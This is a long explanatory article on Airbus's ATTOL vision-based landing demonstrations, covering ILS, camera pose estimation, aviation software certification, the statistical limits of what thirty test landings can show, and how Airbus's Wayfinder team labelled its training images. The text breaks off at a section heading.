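# Airbus's autonomous taxi, take-off and landing demonstrations and the problem of validating them

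## Landing by camera, and how aircraft software is approved

Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) was a demonstration project that Airbus ran from June 2018 to June 2020. Its test aircraft, an A350-1000 airliner, taxied, took off and landed using cameras and image recognition. Airliners had already been landing automatically for decades by following radio signals from antennas on the ground. Vision-based landing replaces those signals with images from an onboard camera. Part of the software that interprets the images is learned, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

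A successful flight shows that such a landing is possible. Before airlines can use it in service, an aviation authority must certify the design, which means formally finding that it meets the safety requirements. For Airbus aircraft, that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose methods developed around radio guidance and hand-written software.

### Landing on a radio beam

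An Instrument Landing System (ILS) has two transmitters. The localizer, an antenna array that normally stands beyond the far end of the runway, gives sideways guidance. The glideslope antenna stands beside the runway and gives vertical guidance, usually along a path that descends at 3 degrees. Both radiate two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz, across the whole beam, in proportions that change with direction. On the ideal path, the receiver in the aircraft measures the two tones as equal. Off the path, one is stronger, and the size of the difference shows the aircraft's angle from the path. Because the receiver compares two parts of a single signal, the result does not depend on the strength of the signal or the distance to the runway.

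The two angles are the localizer deviation and the glideslope deviation, and a pilot or an autopilot lands by keeping both near zero. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an article from a company team that worked with ATTOL on its vision software, gives the entire glideslope range as only 0.7 degrees either side of the path.

ILS approaches are categorised by decision height, the height at which a pilot who cannot see enough of the runway or its lights must climb away and try again. Category I has a decision height of 60 metres (200 feet) or more, and category II goes down to 30 metres. Category III covers anything lower, including approaches with no decision height at all, in visibility of less than 300 metres along the runway. The ground equipment must also suit the category. Monitors check the beam continuously and shut it down if it strays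 outside strict limits. They do this within 10 seconds for a category I localizer and in under 2 seconds for category III.

Pilots can see so little in category III conditions that they normally use autoland, in which the autopilot uses the two deviations to steer the aircraft to touchdown. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022), an automatic landing system includes every sensor, computer, actuator and power supply that the aeroplane needs to reach the ground under automatic control, and the means of steering it along the runway afterwards. The landing must be at least as safe as a manual one. EASA does not allow manufacturers to scale down the failure probabilities to reflect the fact that crews use the system for only a small share of their landings. For decision heights below 15 metres, EASA requires a fail-operational system, which can still complete the landing after a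 failure.

Few airports have the equipment for this. Airbus aircraft operate from nearly 4,000 airports, but by Airbus's count fewer than 1,000 airports have an ILS of any kind and fewer than 100 have category III. At most, then, one in four of the airports Airbus aircraft use has an ILS, and one in forty has category III. Airbus gave no source for these numbers, so they are best treated as orders of magnitude. The article also treats autoland as possible only on category III runways, which is a little too strict because EASA allows a flight manual to state that automatic landing is possible with lower grades of ground equipment. The number of airports where an airliner can land automatically therefore lies between the two smaller figures. Either figure supports Airbus's conclusion that an aircraft meant to land itself almost anywhere cannot depend on radio antennas at every airport.

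Besides being costly, ILS can reduce the landing rate. Vehicles and aircraft near the antennas can disturb the beam, so controllers keep certain taxiways clear and space arrivals further apart. In *LARD*, researchers from Airbus and several French partners cite this lower landing rate as one reason full automatic landing remains a bad-weather procedure (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025). They also consider future airliners with a single pilot, who might not manage every task of the final approach alone.

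Satellite navigation, like a camera, spares an airport the cost of an ILS, and by 2015 more airports in the United States supported ILS-like satellite approaches than had ILS installations. However, satellite signals are weak and therefore easy to jam or falsify, and satellite landing systems that reach category III need their own ground station. A camera needs nothing from the airport except a visible runway, but an ordinary camera is of little use in the fog for which category III exists. The case for cameras therefore rests much more on the thousands of airports without an ILS and the many days of fair weather than on replacing ILS where it is most valuable.

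### From image to autopilot

Student pilots learn to land by eye, using the runway's apparent size and shape to judge their distance from it and whether they are on the right path. Through the windscreen, a runway looks like a trapezoid that is wider at the near end. It looks symmetrical when the aircraft is on the extended centreline and appears to lean when the aircraft is to either side. It looks tall if the approach is too high and flat if it is too low.

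A vision-based landing system calculates the same information from images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage chain adapted from a design by Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft. The first stage, the runway detector, is an entirely learned component that searches the whole image and returns a bounding box, a rectangle around the runway.

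Detection is a separate stage because a distant runway fills very little of the camera image. If the camera takes images 2,448 pixels wide with a field of view of 60 degrees, a runway 45 metres wide spans fewer than 20 of those pixels at a distance of 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres). Once the detector has drawn a box around the runway, the software can crop the image and process only the small part that contains it.

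Next the software finds the four corners of the runway in the cropped image and gives each a position in pixels. Cappi and colleagues describe only the last stage of their chain as free of machine learning, which implies that the corner finder is learned too. For a long time, researchers instead looked for runways with hand-written image processing, which picks out edges and straight lines and compares them with known patterns. Ducoffe and colleagues object that such methods rely heavily on expert knowledge of the particular setting, cope poorly with other objects near the runway, and work poorly in new places. Airbus also called hand-crafted methods too brittle outside controlled conditions, but did not publish a measured comparison.

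Pose estimation, which computes the position and attitude of the aircraft relative to the runway, is ordinary geometry. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies X metres to the side, Y metres up or down and Z metres ahead appears in the image at

u = f · X / Z and v = f · Y / Z,

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. The pose has six unknowns: three for position and three for the angles of pitch, roll and yaw. Each corner supplies two numbers, u and v, so four corners supply eight, which is more than enough. A solver starts from a guess at the pose, computes where the corners of the real runway would appear from there, and alters the guess until the computed corners lie as close as possible to the ones in the image.

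For this the solver needs the runway's true dimensions, because a runway half the size would look the same from half the distance. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the corner positions. In the example above, a one-pixel error in the runway's width would shift the estimated distance by roughly 300 metres if the width were the only clue. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the corner method and add that it becomes unstable when part of the runway is hidden.

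The last step is to convert the pose into deviations. Suppose the aircraft is 3,000 metres short of the aiming point (the target painted 300 metres beyond the start of the runway), 165 metres up and 20 metres left of the centreline. Its path angle is arctan(165/3000), or 3.15 degrees, which is 0.15 degrees above a 3-degree path. The sideways angle at the aiming point is arctan(20/3000), or 0.38 degrees. (A true localizer deviation would be smaller, because the localizer antenna is much further away, past the other end of the runway.) The autopilot receives these values in place of those from the ILS, and in principle its steering rules can stay the same.

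Some designs combine the steps. The Wayfinder team at Airbus trained a single network to output bounding boxes, the distance and both deviations, so the network does much of the geometric calculation itself.

### Training data and the limits of use

To train a runway detector, engineers collect images in which a person or a program has already marked the runway. They repeatedly run the network on these images, called the training data, compare its boxes with the marked ones, and adjust the numbers inside the network to reduce the difference. A trained network may do very well on its training images and badly on all others. Generalisation is its ability to give right answers on images not used in training. According to Airbus, a network trained only on sunny images may struggle with clouds, and one trained on a single runway will fit only that runway.

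Ducoffe and colleagues distinguish two tests of generalisation. In the first, the detector must find runways that were absent from its training data. In the second, engineers train it on computer-generated images and test it on real footage of the same runways. A detector could pass the first test and still fail the second because its training images did not include haze, glare or the effects of a real lens.

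A claim that a detector generalises is meaningless unless it specifies the conditions in which the detector must work. These conditions, such as distance, angles, weather and runway type, make up the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving on roads, which applies an ODD to the driving system or one of its features. Cappi and colleagues point out that EASA instead applies it to the AI constituent, the part of a larger system that contains the trained model.

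For landing, Cappi and colleagues define an approach cone that runs from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08 nautical miles from the aiming point, with a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and a sideways angle of up to 4 degrees either way. Yaw and roll may reach 10 degrees in either direction, and pitch must lie between −8 and 0 degrees. They also require that the runway have the usual striped marking at its threshold, that the whole runway be in view, and that the aircraft be inside the approach cone of only one runway. They added the last condition because it is hard to tell from the detector alone which of two parallel runways the crew means to use. An ODD therefore reflects what the designers could not solve as well as what the operation requires, and Cappi and colleagues accept that such a restriction must be negotiated with the designers of the whole system.

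Geometry is easy to specify because it is already numerical, but weather is harder to translate into properties of an image. If the system has to work in mist, someone must decide what range of contrast and brightness counts as mist, and justify the choice. Cappi and colleagues also draw on ISO 34503, another road-vehicle standard, for the principle that designers must ensure the system operates only inside its ODD and switches off elsewhere. This requires a way to detect when the aircraft has left the ODD.

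### How an authority approves flight software

Approval of any aircraft system starts from the harm its failure could do. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), EASA's American counterpart, describes the method. It offers one acceptable way to comply with the American rule 25.1309, and EASA has its own rule of the same number. The manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail, ranks each failure by its worst effect, and shows that failures with worse effects are rarer. The severity also determines the development assurance level, a letter that sets how strict the development process must be. The letters in the table follow the encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1*, and the rest comes from the FAA.

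| Severity | Effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
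| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The figure of one in a billion is partly a convention. Accident records once suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with perhaps a tenth of them due to aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, acknowledges that the hundred was arbitrary.

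Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying, because a single aircraft would need some 114,000 years in the air to accumulate a billion hours. Analysts instead work from the failure rates of parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This result is only as reliable as the assumption that the channels fail independently, and the FAA generally does not accept a calculation without engineering judgement to support it. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe and that manufacturers look for common causes that could disable several channels together.

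This arithmetic does not apply to software, because a program does not wear out. Any error in it was there from the start, and two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. The FAA notes that engineers traditionally caught design errors by testing a system exhaustively, which still works for simple equipment. For complex systems this is impossible or impractical, because nobody can list all the states or run all the tests. Developers instead use development assurance, which means providing evidence that a disciplined process has found and removed errors. More evidence is needed where an error could do more damage. The accepted guidelines are ARP4754 for aircraft and systems, DO-254 for electronic hardware and DO-178 for software.

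The current edition of the software standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and centres on traceability. Engineers break down what the system must do into high-level software requirements, break those down into detailed ones, and write code to satisfy the detailed ones. They record the links so that every requirement can be traced to code and every line of code back to a requirement. They also write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

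In a conventional autoland, the autopilot raises the nose shortly before touchdown to soften the landing, a manoeuvre called the flare. EASA's limits require the wheels to touch down between 60 and 823 metres beyond the threshold and, on a runway 45 metres wide, the outer landing gear to stay within 21 metres of the centreline. An acceptable rate for breaching any one of these limits is one landing in a million on average. When a variable such as the landing weight is fixed at its worst value, the acceptable rate is one in 100,000, and the far limit moves to 914 metres.

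A manufacturer demonstrates this mainly by simulating landings with varying wind, weight, centre of gravity and beam errors. EASA provides models of the beam errors. The manufacturer then flies a series of real landings, typically about 100, to show that the simulation matches the aircraft. A hundred landings are too few to reveal a one-in-a-million event, so the simulation provides the many landings needed. EASA wrote the specification for ILS and two related systems, one using microwaves and the other using satellites with a ground station. A camera is not among the accepted sources of guidance.

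The ground before the runway also matters, because the flare typically depends on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above whatever is directly below the aircraft. EASA therefore expects manufacturers to examine difficult terrain. One of its examples from real airports is a sea wall that rises 6 metres, 60 metres short of the threshold. Such a sudden change in measured height could start the flare at the wrong moment.

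The software is written to meet requirements that a person can read. A simplified one might be "begin the flare when autoland is engaged, the height reading is valid, and the height is below 50 feet." The matching line of code has three conditions, each true or false, which makes eight combinations. One test with all three true executes the statement that starts the flare, which satisfies level C. Level B needs a further test in which the flare does not start. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, needs at least four tests: one with all three conditions true, and one for each condition made false while the other two stay true. If the measurements show code that no test has reached, the engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no reason to be there.

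## 2018–2020: the ATTOL flights and what they can prove

Airbus had been working on landing by camera for at least sixteen years when it launched ATTOL. *Procédé de guidage d’un aéronef en phase finale d’atterrissage et dispositif correspondant* (Robert, Juanole and Devy), a patent application that Airbus France first filed in January 2002, proposed a camera that photographs the ground and software that finds an airport in the picture, selects a runway and follows it from image to image. A later Airbus application, *Autonomous and Automatic Landing Method and System* (Gibert, Perrin and Puyou, 2015), proposed landing an aircraft automatically using runway features that software extracts from camera images.

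This older research relied on geometry and took two forms, which Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA (France's national aerospace laboratory) explain in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner* (2024). In image-based control, the software compares the current image with the one a camera would take on a perfect approach, where the runway is centred and symmetrical, and steers to reduce the difference, without needing the aircraft's position. Pose-based control relies on pose estimation and ILS-style deviations, like the chain that Cappi and colleagues describe.

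At Airbus, Gibert and Puyou used image-based control in *Landing of an Airliner Using Image Based Visual Servoing*. They steered a simulated airliner down the final approach using three features of the runway's image and the aircraft's inertial sensors, without ILS, GPS or prior knowledge of the runway. Image-based control tolerates a poorly calibrated camera, but it requires entirely new steering rules, which an authority would also have to approve. Kraïem and colleagues report that manufacturers therefore lean towards pose-based control, which can feed an autopilot that is already certified. They also cite Gibert's later finding that the software must detect at least two points on the runway, or its two side lines, to track the aircraft's deviations during the landing.

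The French national research agency (ANR) funded a project in the same field, VISIOLAND. Meriaux, an engineer who worked on it, describes it as an Airbus-led search for new visual methods of landing an aircraft automatically. ONERA hosted the project's website, and the organisers of a 2017 conference session for the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) expected papers from it. ONERA researchers Burlion, de Plinval and Mouyon had already published a paper on landing transport aircraft by camera in 2014, which *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) lists as a precedent.

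This research lacked flight tests. *New pose estimation scheme in perspective vision system during civil aircraft landing* drew all its results from a simulator, although Airbus also used that simulator for certification. The partners in VISION, a European-Japanese project on vision-based guidance, named the lack of flight validation as one reason industry was slow to adopt such methods, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

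### From the first take-off to the last landing

Airbus launched ATTOL on 1 June 2018 and put Airbus UpNext, its subsidiary for technology demonstrators, in charge. In Airbus' *Is autonomy the future of aerial mobility?* (2020), project leader Sébastien Giuliano said the aim was to land automatically using only onboard equipment, without ILS or GPS.

The first milestone was a take-off from Toulouse-Blagnac at around 10:15 a.m. on 18 December 2019. Airbus (2020) announced a month later that the crew of two pilots and three engineers had made eight take-offs in four and a half hours. Test pilot Yann Beaufils described the sequence. The crew engaged the autopilot while lining up and waiting for clearance, pushed the thrust levers to the take-off setting, and then only monitored. The aircraft accelerated along the centreline, raised its nose at a speed the crew had entered in the system, and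 climbed away.

The crew therefore still had to set the thrust in these "fully automatic" take-offs. The cameras probably only kept the aircraft straight. FlightGlobal reported that the vision system started the rotation (the lifting of the nose) as well as tracking the centreline, but Beaufils linked the rotation to speed, which an airliner measures without a camera.

Giuliano gave the fullest technical account in an interview, Avionics International's *Airbus ATTOL Project Lead Describes Technology Behind Vision-based A350 Takeoff* (2020). The flight control computer was the only part of the existing avionics that Airbus modified. Engineers connected it to cameras and extra computers on a demonstration platform that "was not an avionics grade platform", meaning that the hardware that interpreted the images was not the kind airliners carry in service. Several Airbus divisions adapted the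 cameras. ONERA, a subcontractor, worked mostly on data fusion, which means combining the camera measurements with data from the aircraft's other instruments. Airbus would not name the supplier of the image recognition technology, but Giuliano compared the technology to methods used in other industries, including carmaking.

It is not certain which sensors the flights used. Airbus listed cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) as the sensors of Project Wayfinder, its Silicon Valley team, but did not specify which of them the A350 carried. Business Insider reported that ATTOL would rely heavily on the cameras in the tail and landing gear that A350 pilots already use when taxiing. This seems to conflict with Giuliano's remark about installing cameras, unless the aircraft used both existing and added cameras.

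Landings followed in April 2020. Stoschek, in *Closed Loop Autonomous Flight Milestone [VIDEO]*, places the first ones in Toulouse and says that Wayfinder's software, which his team wrote, guided the aircraft for the first time. This software therefore did not steer the December take-offs. "Closed loop" means that the software's output moved the aircraft, which changed the next image and so the next output. Warwick, in *Airbus A350 Demonstrates Fully Autonomous Vision-Based Landing*, also dates the closed-loop flight to April and says it included taxiing and take-off.

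Aviation Today's *Airbus Concludes ATTOL Project That Featured ‘World-First’ Automated Takeoffs and Landings* (2020) conflicts with Stoschek's account, linking the first autonomous landing to a flight to Beijing for medical supplies during the pandemic. The article drew on a talk by Grazia Vittadini, then Airbus's chief technology officer, but its quotes from her do not mention Beijing. Stoschek's account is more reliable because he ran Wayfinder. Vittadini said the hardest part was persuading the pilots to do nothing and keep their hands off the throttle, but New Atlas noticed a pilot's hand hovering over the stick in the video of the December take-off. A trained crew was ready to take over throughout the tests.

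Airbus closed the project on 29 June 2020. Airbus (2020) reports more than 500 test flights. About 450 of them gathered raw video to support and refine the algorithms, and according to New Atlas, pilots flew these entirely by hand. Six more flights tested the autonomous functions, "each one including five take-offs and landings per run".

Airbus accounted for 450 flights and then six more out of a total of over 500, leaving more than forty undescribed. The December session had eight take-offs rather than five, so it was probably not one of the six. Its landings could not have been vision-based, because Airbus still listed vision-based landing as a future step in January. Airbus's wording is usually, and naturally, read as six flights with five landings each, or thirty landings in total, but Airbus never confirmed that the cameras guided all thirty or that all thirty succeeded.

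### What Airbus did not publish

A test report on an automatic landing system would normally start with where the wheels touched down and how far the aircraft was from the centreline. Airbus has not released the distribution of either measurement for ATTOL, or the localizer and glideslope deviations during the approaches. It also gave no count of disengagements, the occasions when a pilot took over or the system handed back control, so "thirty landings" could mean thirty attempts that all worked or thirty successes out of a larger number. Airbus did not list the airports or state the range of visibility, wind, light or runway surface.

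How much the learned component contributed to control is also unknown, which affects what a successful landing proves. The data fusion that Giuliano mentioned blends the camera's measurements with "existing parameters", which he did not identify. They could have included inertial measurements, radio height or even satellite position, which the project was meant to do without. In a design that Kraïem and colleagues published four years after ATTOL, a filter merges inertial and visual measurements and can make up for a measurement that fails. Their runway finder uses ordinary image processing with no learning. If ATTOL's fusion worked in a similar way, the detector could have lost the runway for a second or two without anyone noticing a change in the flight path, and the aircraft would still have landed successfully.

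Airbus engineers may have told their peers more. The programme of the Flight Test Safety Workshop includes *Vision-Based Landing System*, a talk by Smith of Airbus, but the organisers forbid using such presentations in articles without the speaker's consent.

### How much thirty landings can show

Suppose that all thirty landings succeeded, that each was independent of the others, and that each had the same unknown probability p of failing. The probability of seeing no failure in n landings is then

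(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For thirty landings it gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. One failure among the thirty would raise the bound to about 15%.

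The one-in-ten figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, based only on the number of landings. It is not an estimate of how often ATTOL would have crashed. A system that failed in one landing out of fifty would be unusable for an airline, yet it would still have a 55% chance of completing thirty landings without a failure.

EASA's touchdown limits allow an autoland system one breach in a million landings. Demonstrating by counting landings that a system meets them would take three million landings without a breach. For a failure that must not occur more than once in a billion landings, it would take three billion landings without a failure.

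Flights that a person controlled should not count towards the bound, because the software had no opportunity to fail at landing. Including them would bring the total to 500 flights and wrongly lower the bound to 0.6%. Engineers can usefully replay the video through the detector afterwards to check its output, but a replay cannot show how an error in one image would have moved the aircraft and affected the next image. Airbus also used this video to refine its algorithms, so a good score on it would be poor evidence that they generalise.

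Counting images instead of approaches does not give a tighter bound on the risk of a failed landing, even on the generous assumption that neighbouring images, which are nearly identical, are independent trials. A camera that takes ten images a second over a two-minute approach produces 1,200, or 36,000 over thirty approaches. If the detector handled every one correctly, the rule of three would put its error rate below 3 in 36,000 per image. But if one bad image is enough to ruin a landing, the next landing needs 1,200 correct images, and the bound on its risk of failure is 1,200 times 3/36,000, which is 10% again.

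The thirty landings were not independent either. The five landings on each flight shared an aircraft, a crew, a camera setting and probably similar weather and light. If low sun blinds the camera on the first approach, it may well do so on the fifth. In the extreme case, where all five succeed or fail together, the thirty landings amount to six independent trials.

The choice of airports matters even more. Toulouse is the only location that Airbus and Stoschek name for the automatic flights. Early in its work with ATTOL, the Wayfinder team had only a few landings at Toulouse-Blagnac to train on. A network that worked only on that runway could still land there thirty times in a row. Thirty landings at Toulouse therefore count as only one trial of whether the network would work at an airport chosen at random.

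| What counts as one trial | Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight in the campaign | 500 | 0.6% |
| Every landing in the six test flights | 30 | 9.5% |
| Every test flight | 6 | 39% |
| Every airport, if all landings were at Toulouse | 1 | 95% |

The last bound excludes almost nothing. The table also assumes that the software stayed the same throughout, which Airbus did not confirm.

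### Why more flying would not solve the problem

Two papers from 1993 made the general case that testing cannot show that software meets the failure rates aviation requires. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, and therefore an average time to failure of ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 114 years, and one failure is not enough to estimate the failure rate reliably.

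In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that an observer with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate, after seeing it run for some period without failure, should give even odds that it will fail within another period of the same length. By the same reasoning, thirty clean ATTOL landings would support an even bet that the next thirty would also be clean. Greater confidence has to come from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who concludes from a thousand hours of failure-free testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must practically have believed it at the outset.

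They did not think the target was absurd. One failure per billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Flight control is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so they suggested that a rate per flight may suit it better than a rate per hour. That reasoning fits a landing system, but changing the unit does not make the problem smaller.

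Engineers also can't fix each fault as it appears and count all the flights together as evidence. Testing reveals large faults early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program depends on a new run without failures. Engineers usually repair a learned component by retraining it, which may change parameters throughout the network, so landings by an earlier version are weak evidence about a later one.

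Redundancy might solve this problem, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered a system that takes a vote among three separately written programs, each wrong once in a million runs. If the programs run once a second and their errors are independent, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

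Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one program fails, another is more likely to fail too. For cameras, such inputs might include a wet runway facing a low sun, where a second detector from a different team would have to deal with the same glare.

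The hundred or so test landings of a conventional autoland could by themselves show only that the failure rate is below 3%, but manufacturers use them to check a simulation. ATTOL's flights could in principle have served the same purpose for a camera system. That would be harder, because the simulator would have to reproduce what runways look like, whereas a simulator of radio guidance has to reproduce only errors in two angles.

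Returning to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. It can still be doubted whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also criticised the usual substitute for measurement, requiring good development practice. Good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, but it does not show that a program with faults will fail less than once in a billion hours. This is a problem for a runway detector, since few people would claim that a trained network is right about every possible image.

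The argument has limits. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but conceded that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves found that testing becomes feasible for a program that receives one input a day and can process it in a tenth of a second, but a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had read fixed numerical limits into their paper. How much a test can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Even with these qualifications, thirty landings is about five orders of magnitude fewer than EASA's touchdown limits alone would require.

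### The reply that ATTOL was only a demonstrator

Airbus can fairly answer that it never offered ATTOL as proof of a failure rate. In 2020, Vittadini named certification as one of the next steps. In June 2026, Airbus called ATTOL a "rapid risk-reduction demonstrator" and said its current vision-based landing work was still in research and far from commercial certification. In an interview for Wormald's *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*, Matthieu Gallas, who leads autonomy work at the company, called the evidence of performance "a critical long-haul journey".

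The reply succeeds for the claim that such a landing is possible, since one example can establish that without statistics. Researchers had reason to worry that a control loop that was stable in a simulator would not be stable in an airliner. Image processing takes time, and Kraïem and colleagues note that the delay affects every later estimate of the aircraft's position. A real camera must also cope with vibration and changing light. The April flights resolved that worry for at least one aircraft and one runway.

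But Airbus also wrote that ATTOL aimed to prove an aircraft could "safely navigate airport environments". Safety depends on how often something goes wrong, so the reply does not help with this claim.

A demonstrator could still have provided useful measurements. Thirty landings are far too few to reveal rare failures, but enough to estimate ordinary accuracy. With thirty independent touchdown points, an engineer can estimate their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, to within about 20% on the low side and 34% on the high side. Clustering among the landings would widen that range, but outsiders could still compare the camera's accuracy with that of ILS in normal conditions.

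The same figures could not simply be extended to the one-in-a-million case. That case lies nearly five standard deviations from the average if the errors follow a normal curve, but Kraïem and colleagues warn that errors in visual measurements do not, because their character changes during the approach and they can include many outliers.

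## 2018–2025: how Airbus trained a network to find the runway

Wayfinder, the team whose software steered the A350 in April 2020, works at Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in Silicon Valley. Its engineers had earlier built the collision avoidance system for Vahana, a small electric air taxi. The team became a separate project in 2018, when it was clear the same technology could help airliners. Oktay Arslan, one of the engineers, calls the software on the A350 the Neural Landing System in Georgia Tech's *The June test of the Wayfinder software was first-ever automated taxi, take-off* (2020). It detected runways and located the aircraft relative to them, using cheap onboard sensors such as cameras and inertial units.

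Georgia Tech also mentions several machine learning models running together. Airbus described only one design from this period in any detail, a single network, and did not say whether it was the version that flew.

### A few landings at Toulouse

The network needed pictures of many runways in varied weather and light, taken from aircraft both on and off the ideal path, but Wayfinder had video of only a few landings at Toulouse-Blagnac. People had drawn boxes around the runway in a small fraction of the images, and no image was labelled with the distance or the two deviations, which the network also had to learn to output.

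A person can see where a runway is in a picture but cannot tell that the aircraft is 0.2 degrees below the glideslope, so hiring more people to draw boxes would have solved only part of the problem. Drawing the boxes is also slow, because a runway 6 kilometres away is so small that annotators have to zoom in until they can see single pixels. Acubed's *Manual Data Labeling for Vision-Based Machine Learning and AI* estimates 40 to 60 seconds per image, with three passes over the data. If every pass takes that long, 100,000 images require 3,300 to 5,000 hours of labour. Acubed expected this to take a crew of 12 to 18 people, working around the clock, a month or more.

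Tired annotators also make more mistakes towards the end of a batch. The only check Acubed found to work used conventional image processing to measure how well each box fitted and propose a corrected one. The annotators then went through the whole data set again, repeating the cycle until their boxes and the corrected ones closely agreed. Close agreement did not prove that the boxes were accurate, because an annotator who sees a suggested box is likely to accept it, and the suggestions came from the kind of hand-crafted method that Airbus had called too brittle for real conditions.

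### Labels from telemetry

Wayfinder's alternative was to compute the labels. An airliner continuously determines its own position and attitude, and from these the engineers calculated the camera's position C and its orientation, a rotation R. They took the coordinates P of the runway's corners and markings from satellite images. Seen from the camera, a corner then lies at

(X, Y, Z) = R · (P − C),

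and the same camera formulas that pose estimation uses convert this into pixels. The distance and both deviations follow directly from the aircraft's position. Every image therefore gets a full set of labels without anyone looking at it.

Errors in the telemetry carry over into the labels. For the camera in the earlier example, which has a focal length of about 2,120 pixels, an attitude error of 0.1 degrees moves the computed runway by almost four pixels at any distance. A sideways position error of 5 metres moves it by about two pixels at 6 kilometres and 18 at 600 metres. If the image and the telemetry are 50 milliseconds apart while the nose is rising at 2 degrees a second, the attitude in the label is wrong by 0.1 degrees. Airbus has not published the accuracy of its labels.

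Acubed's *The Role of Data Curation and Data Labeling in Vision-Based Machine Learning* warns that a well-trained network reproduces the errors in its labels. Random errors partly cancel over many images, but a constant error does not. For example, if the camera is tilted 0.1 degrees from its recorded angle, the network learns to draw every box four pixels off. Labels on test images from the same camera are off by the same amount, so the test score does not reveal the error. The error would appear only when engineers moved the network to an aircraft whose camera had a different tilt.

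Wayfinder moved between aircraft. Most of its later images came from a small propeller aeroplane, a Beechcraft Baron, which at first carried a single camera in the cockpit. Paul Smith, who directs flight testing at Acubed, recalls in King Air Magazine's *Pioneering the Future of Aviation Safety* that the plastic canopy caused a lot of distortion. Simple camera formulas don't account for distortion, so unless engineers correct for it, the computed corners don't line up with the real ones. Acubed's next aircraft has cameras mounted on its nose and tail, and a separate high-accuracy inertial unit supplies their location.

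Bad weather causes a different kind of label error, because projection marks where the runway should appear even when a cloud hides it. A network trained on such labels learns to mark runways that are not visible in the image, and these guesses look the same as real detections. Acubed's *Data Diversity for Machine Learning and AI* (2021) reports that the team was still extending its labelling software to handle hidden runways.

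### Simulated approaches

While the team waited for more flight data, it generated images with X-Plane Pro, a flight simulator. The engineers matched the real camera's resolution and lens. They also used ReShade, a program that alters a simulator's finished images, to imitate how a sensor adjusts its exposure and loses detail in very bright areas. X-Plane users had already modelled many airports in detail, and the team could choose the weather and the time of day.

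Synthetic labels are exact because the simulator stores the position of every object. According to Acubed's *Automatic Data Labeling Strategies for Vision-Based Machine Learning and AI*, computer graphics can also produce hundreds of thousands of labelled images in hours or days.

Airbus also had the simulated aircraft wander erratically around the approach path. Test pilots fly close to the ideal path, so on their approaches both deviations are nearly always close to zero. A network that always output zero, regardless of the image, would have a small average error on such data. Only approaches that stray from the path can show whether a network measures the deviations at all, so both the training data and the test data need them.

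A network trained on synthetic images may come to rely on details the simulator draws the same way every time, such as a clean painted edge or a uniform grass texture. Researchers in Toulouse later used public datasets to test how well training on simulated images carries over to real ones.

### One network with five outputs

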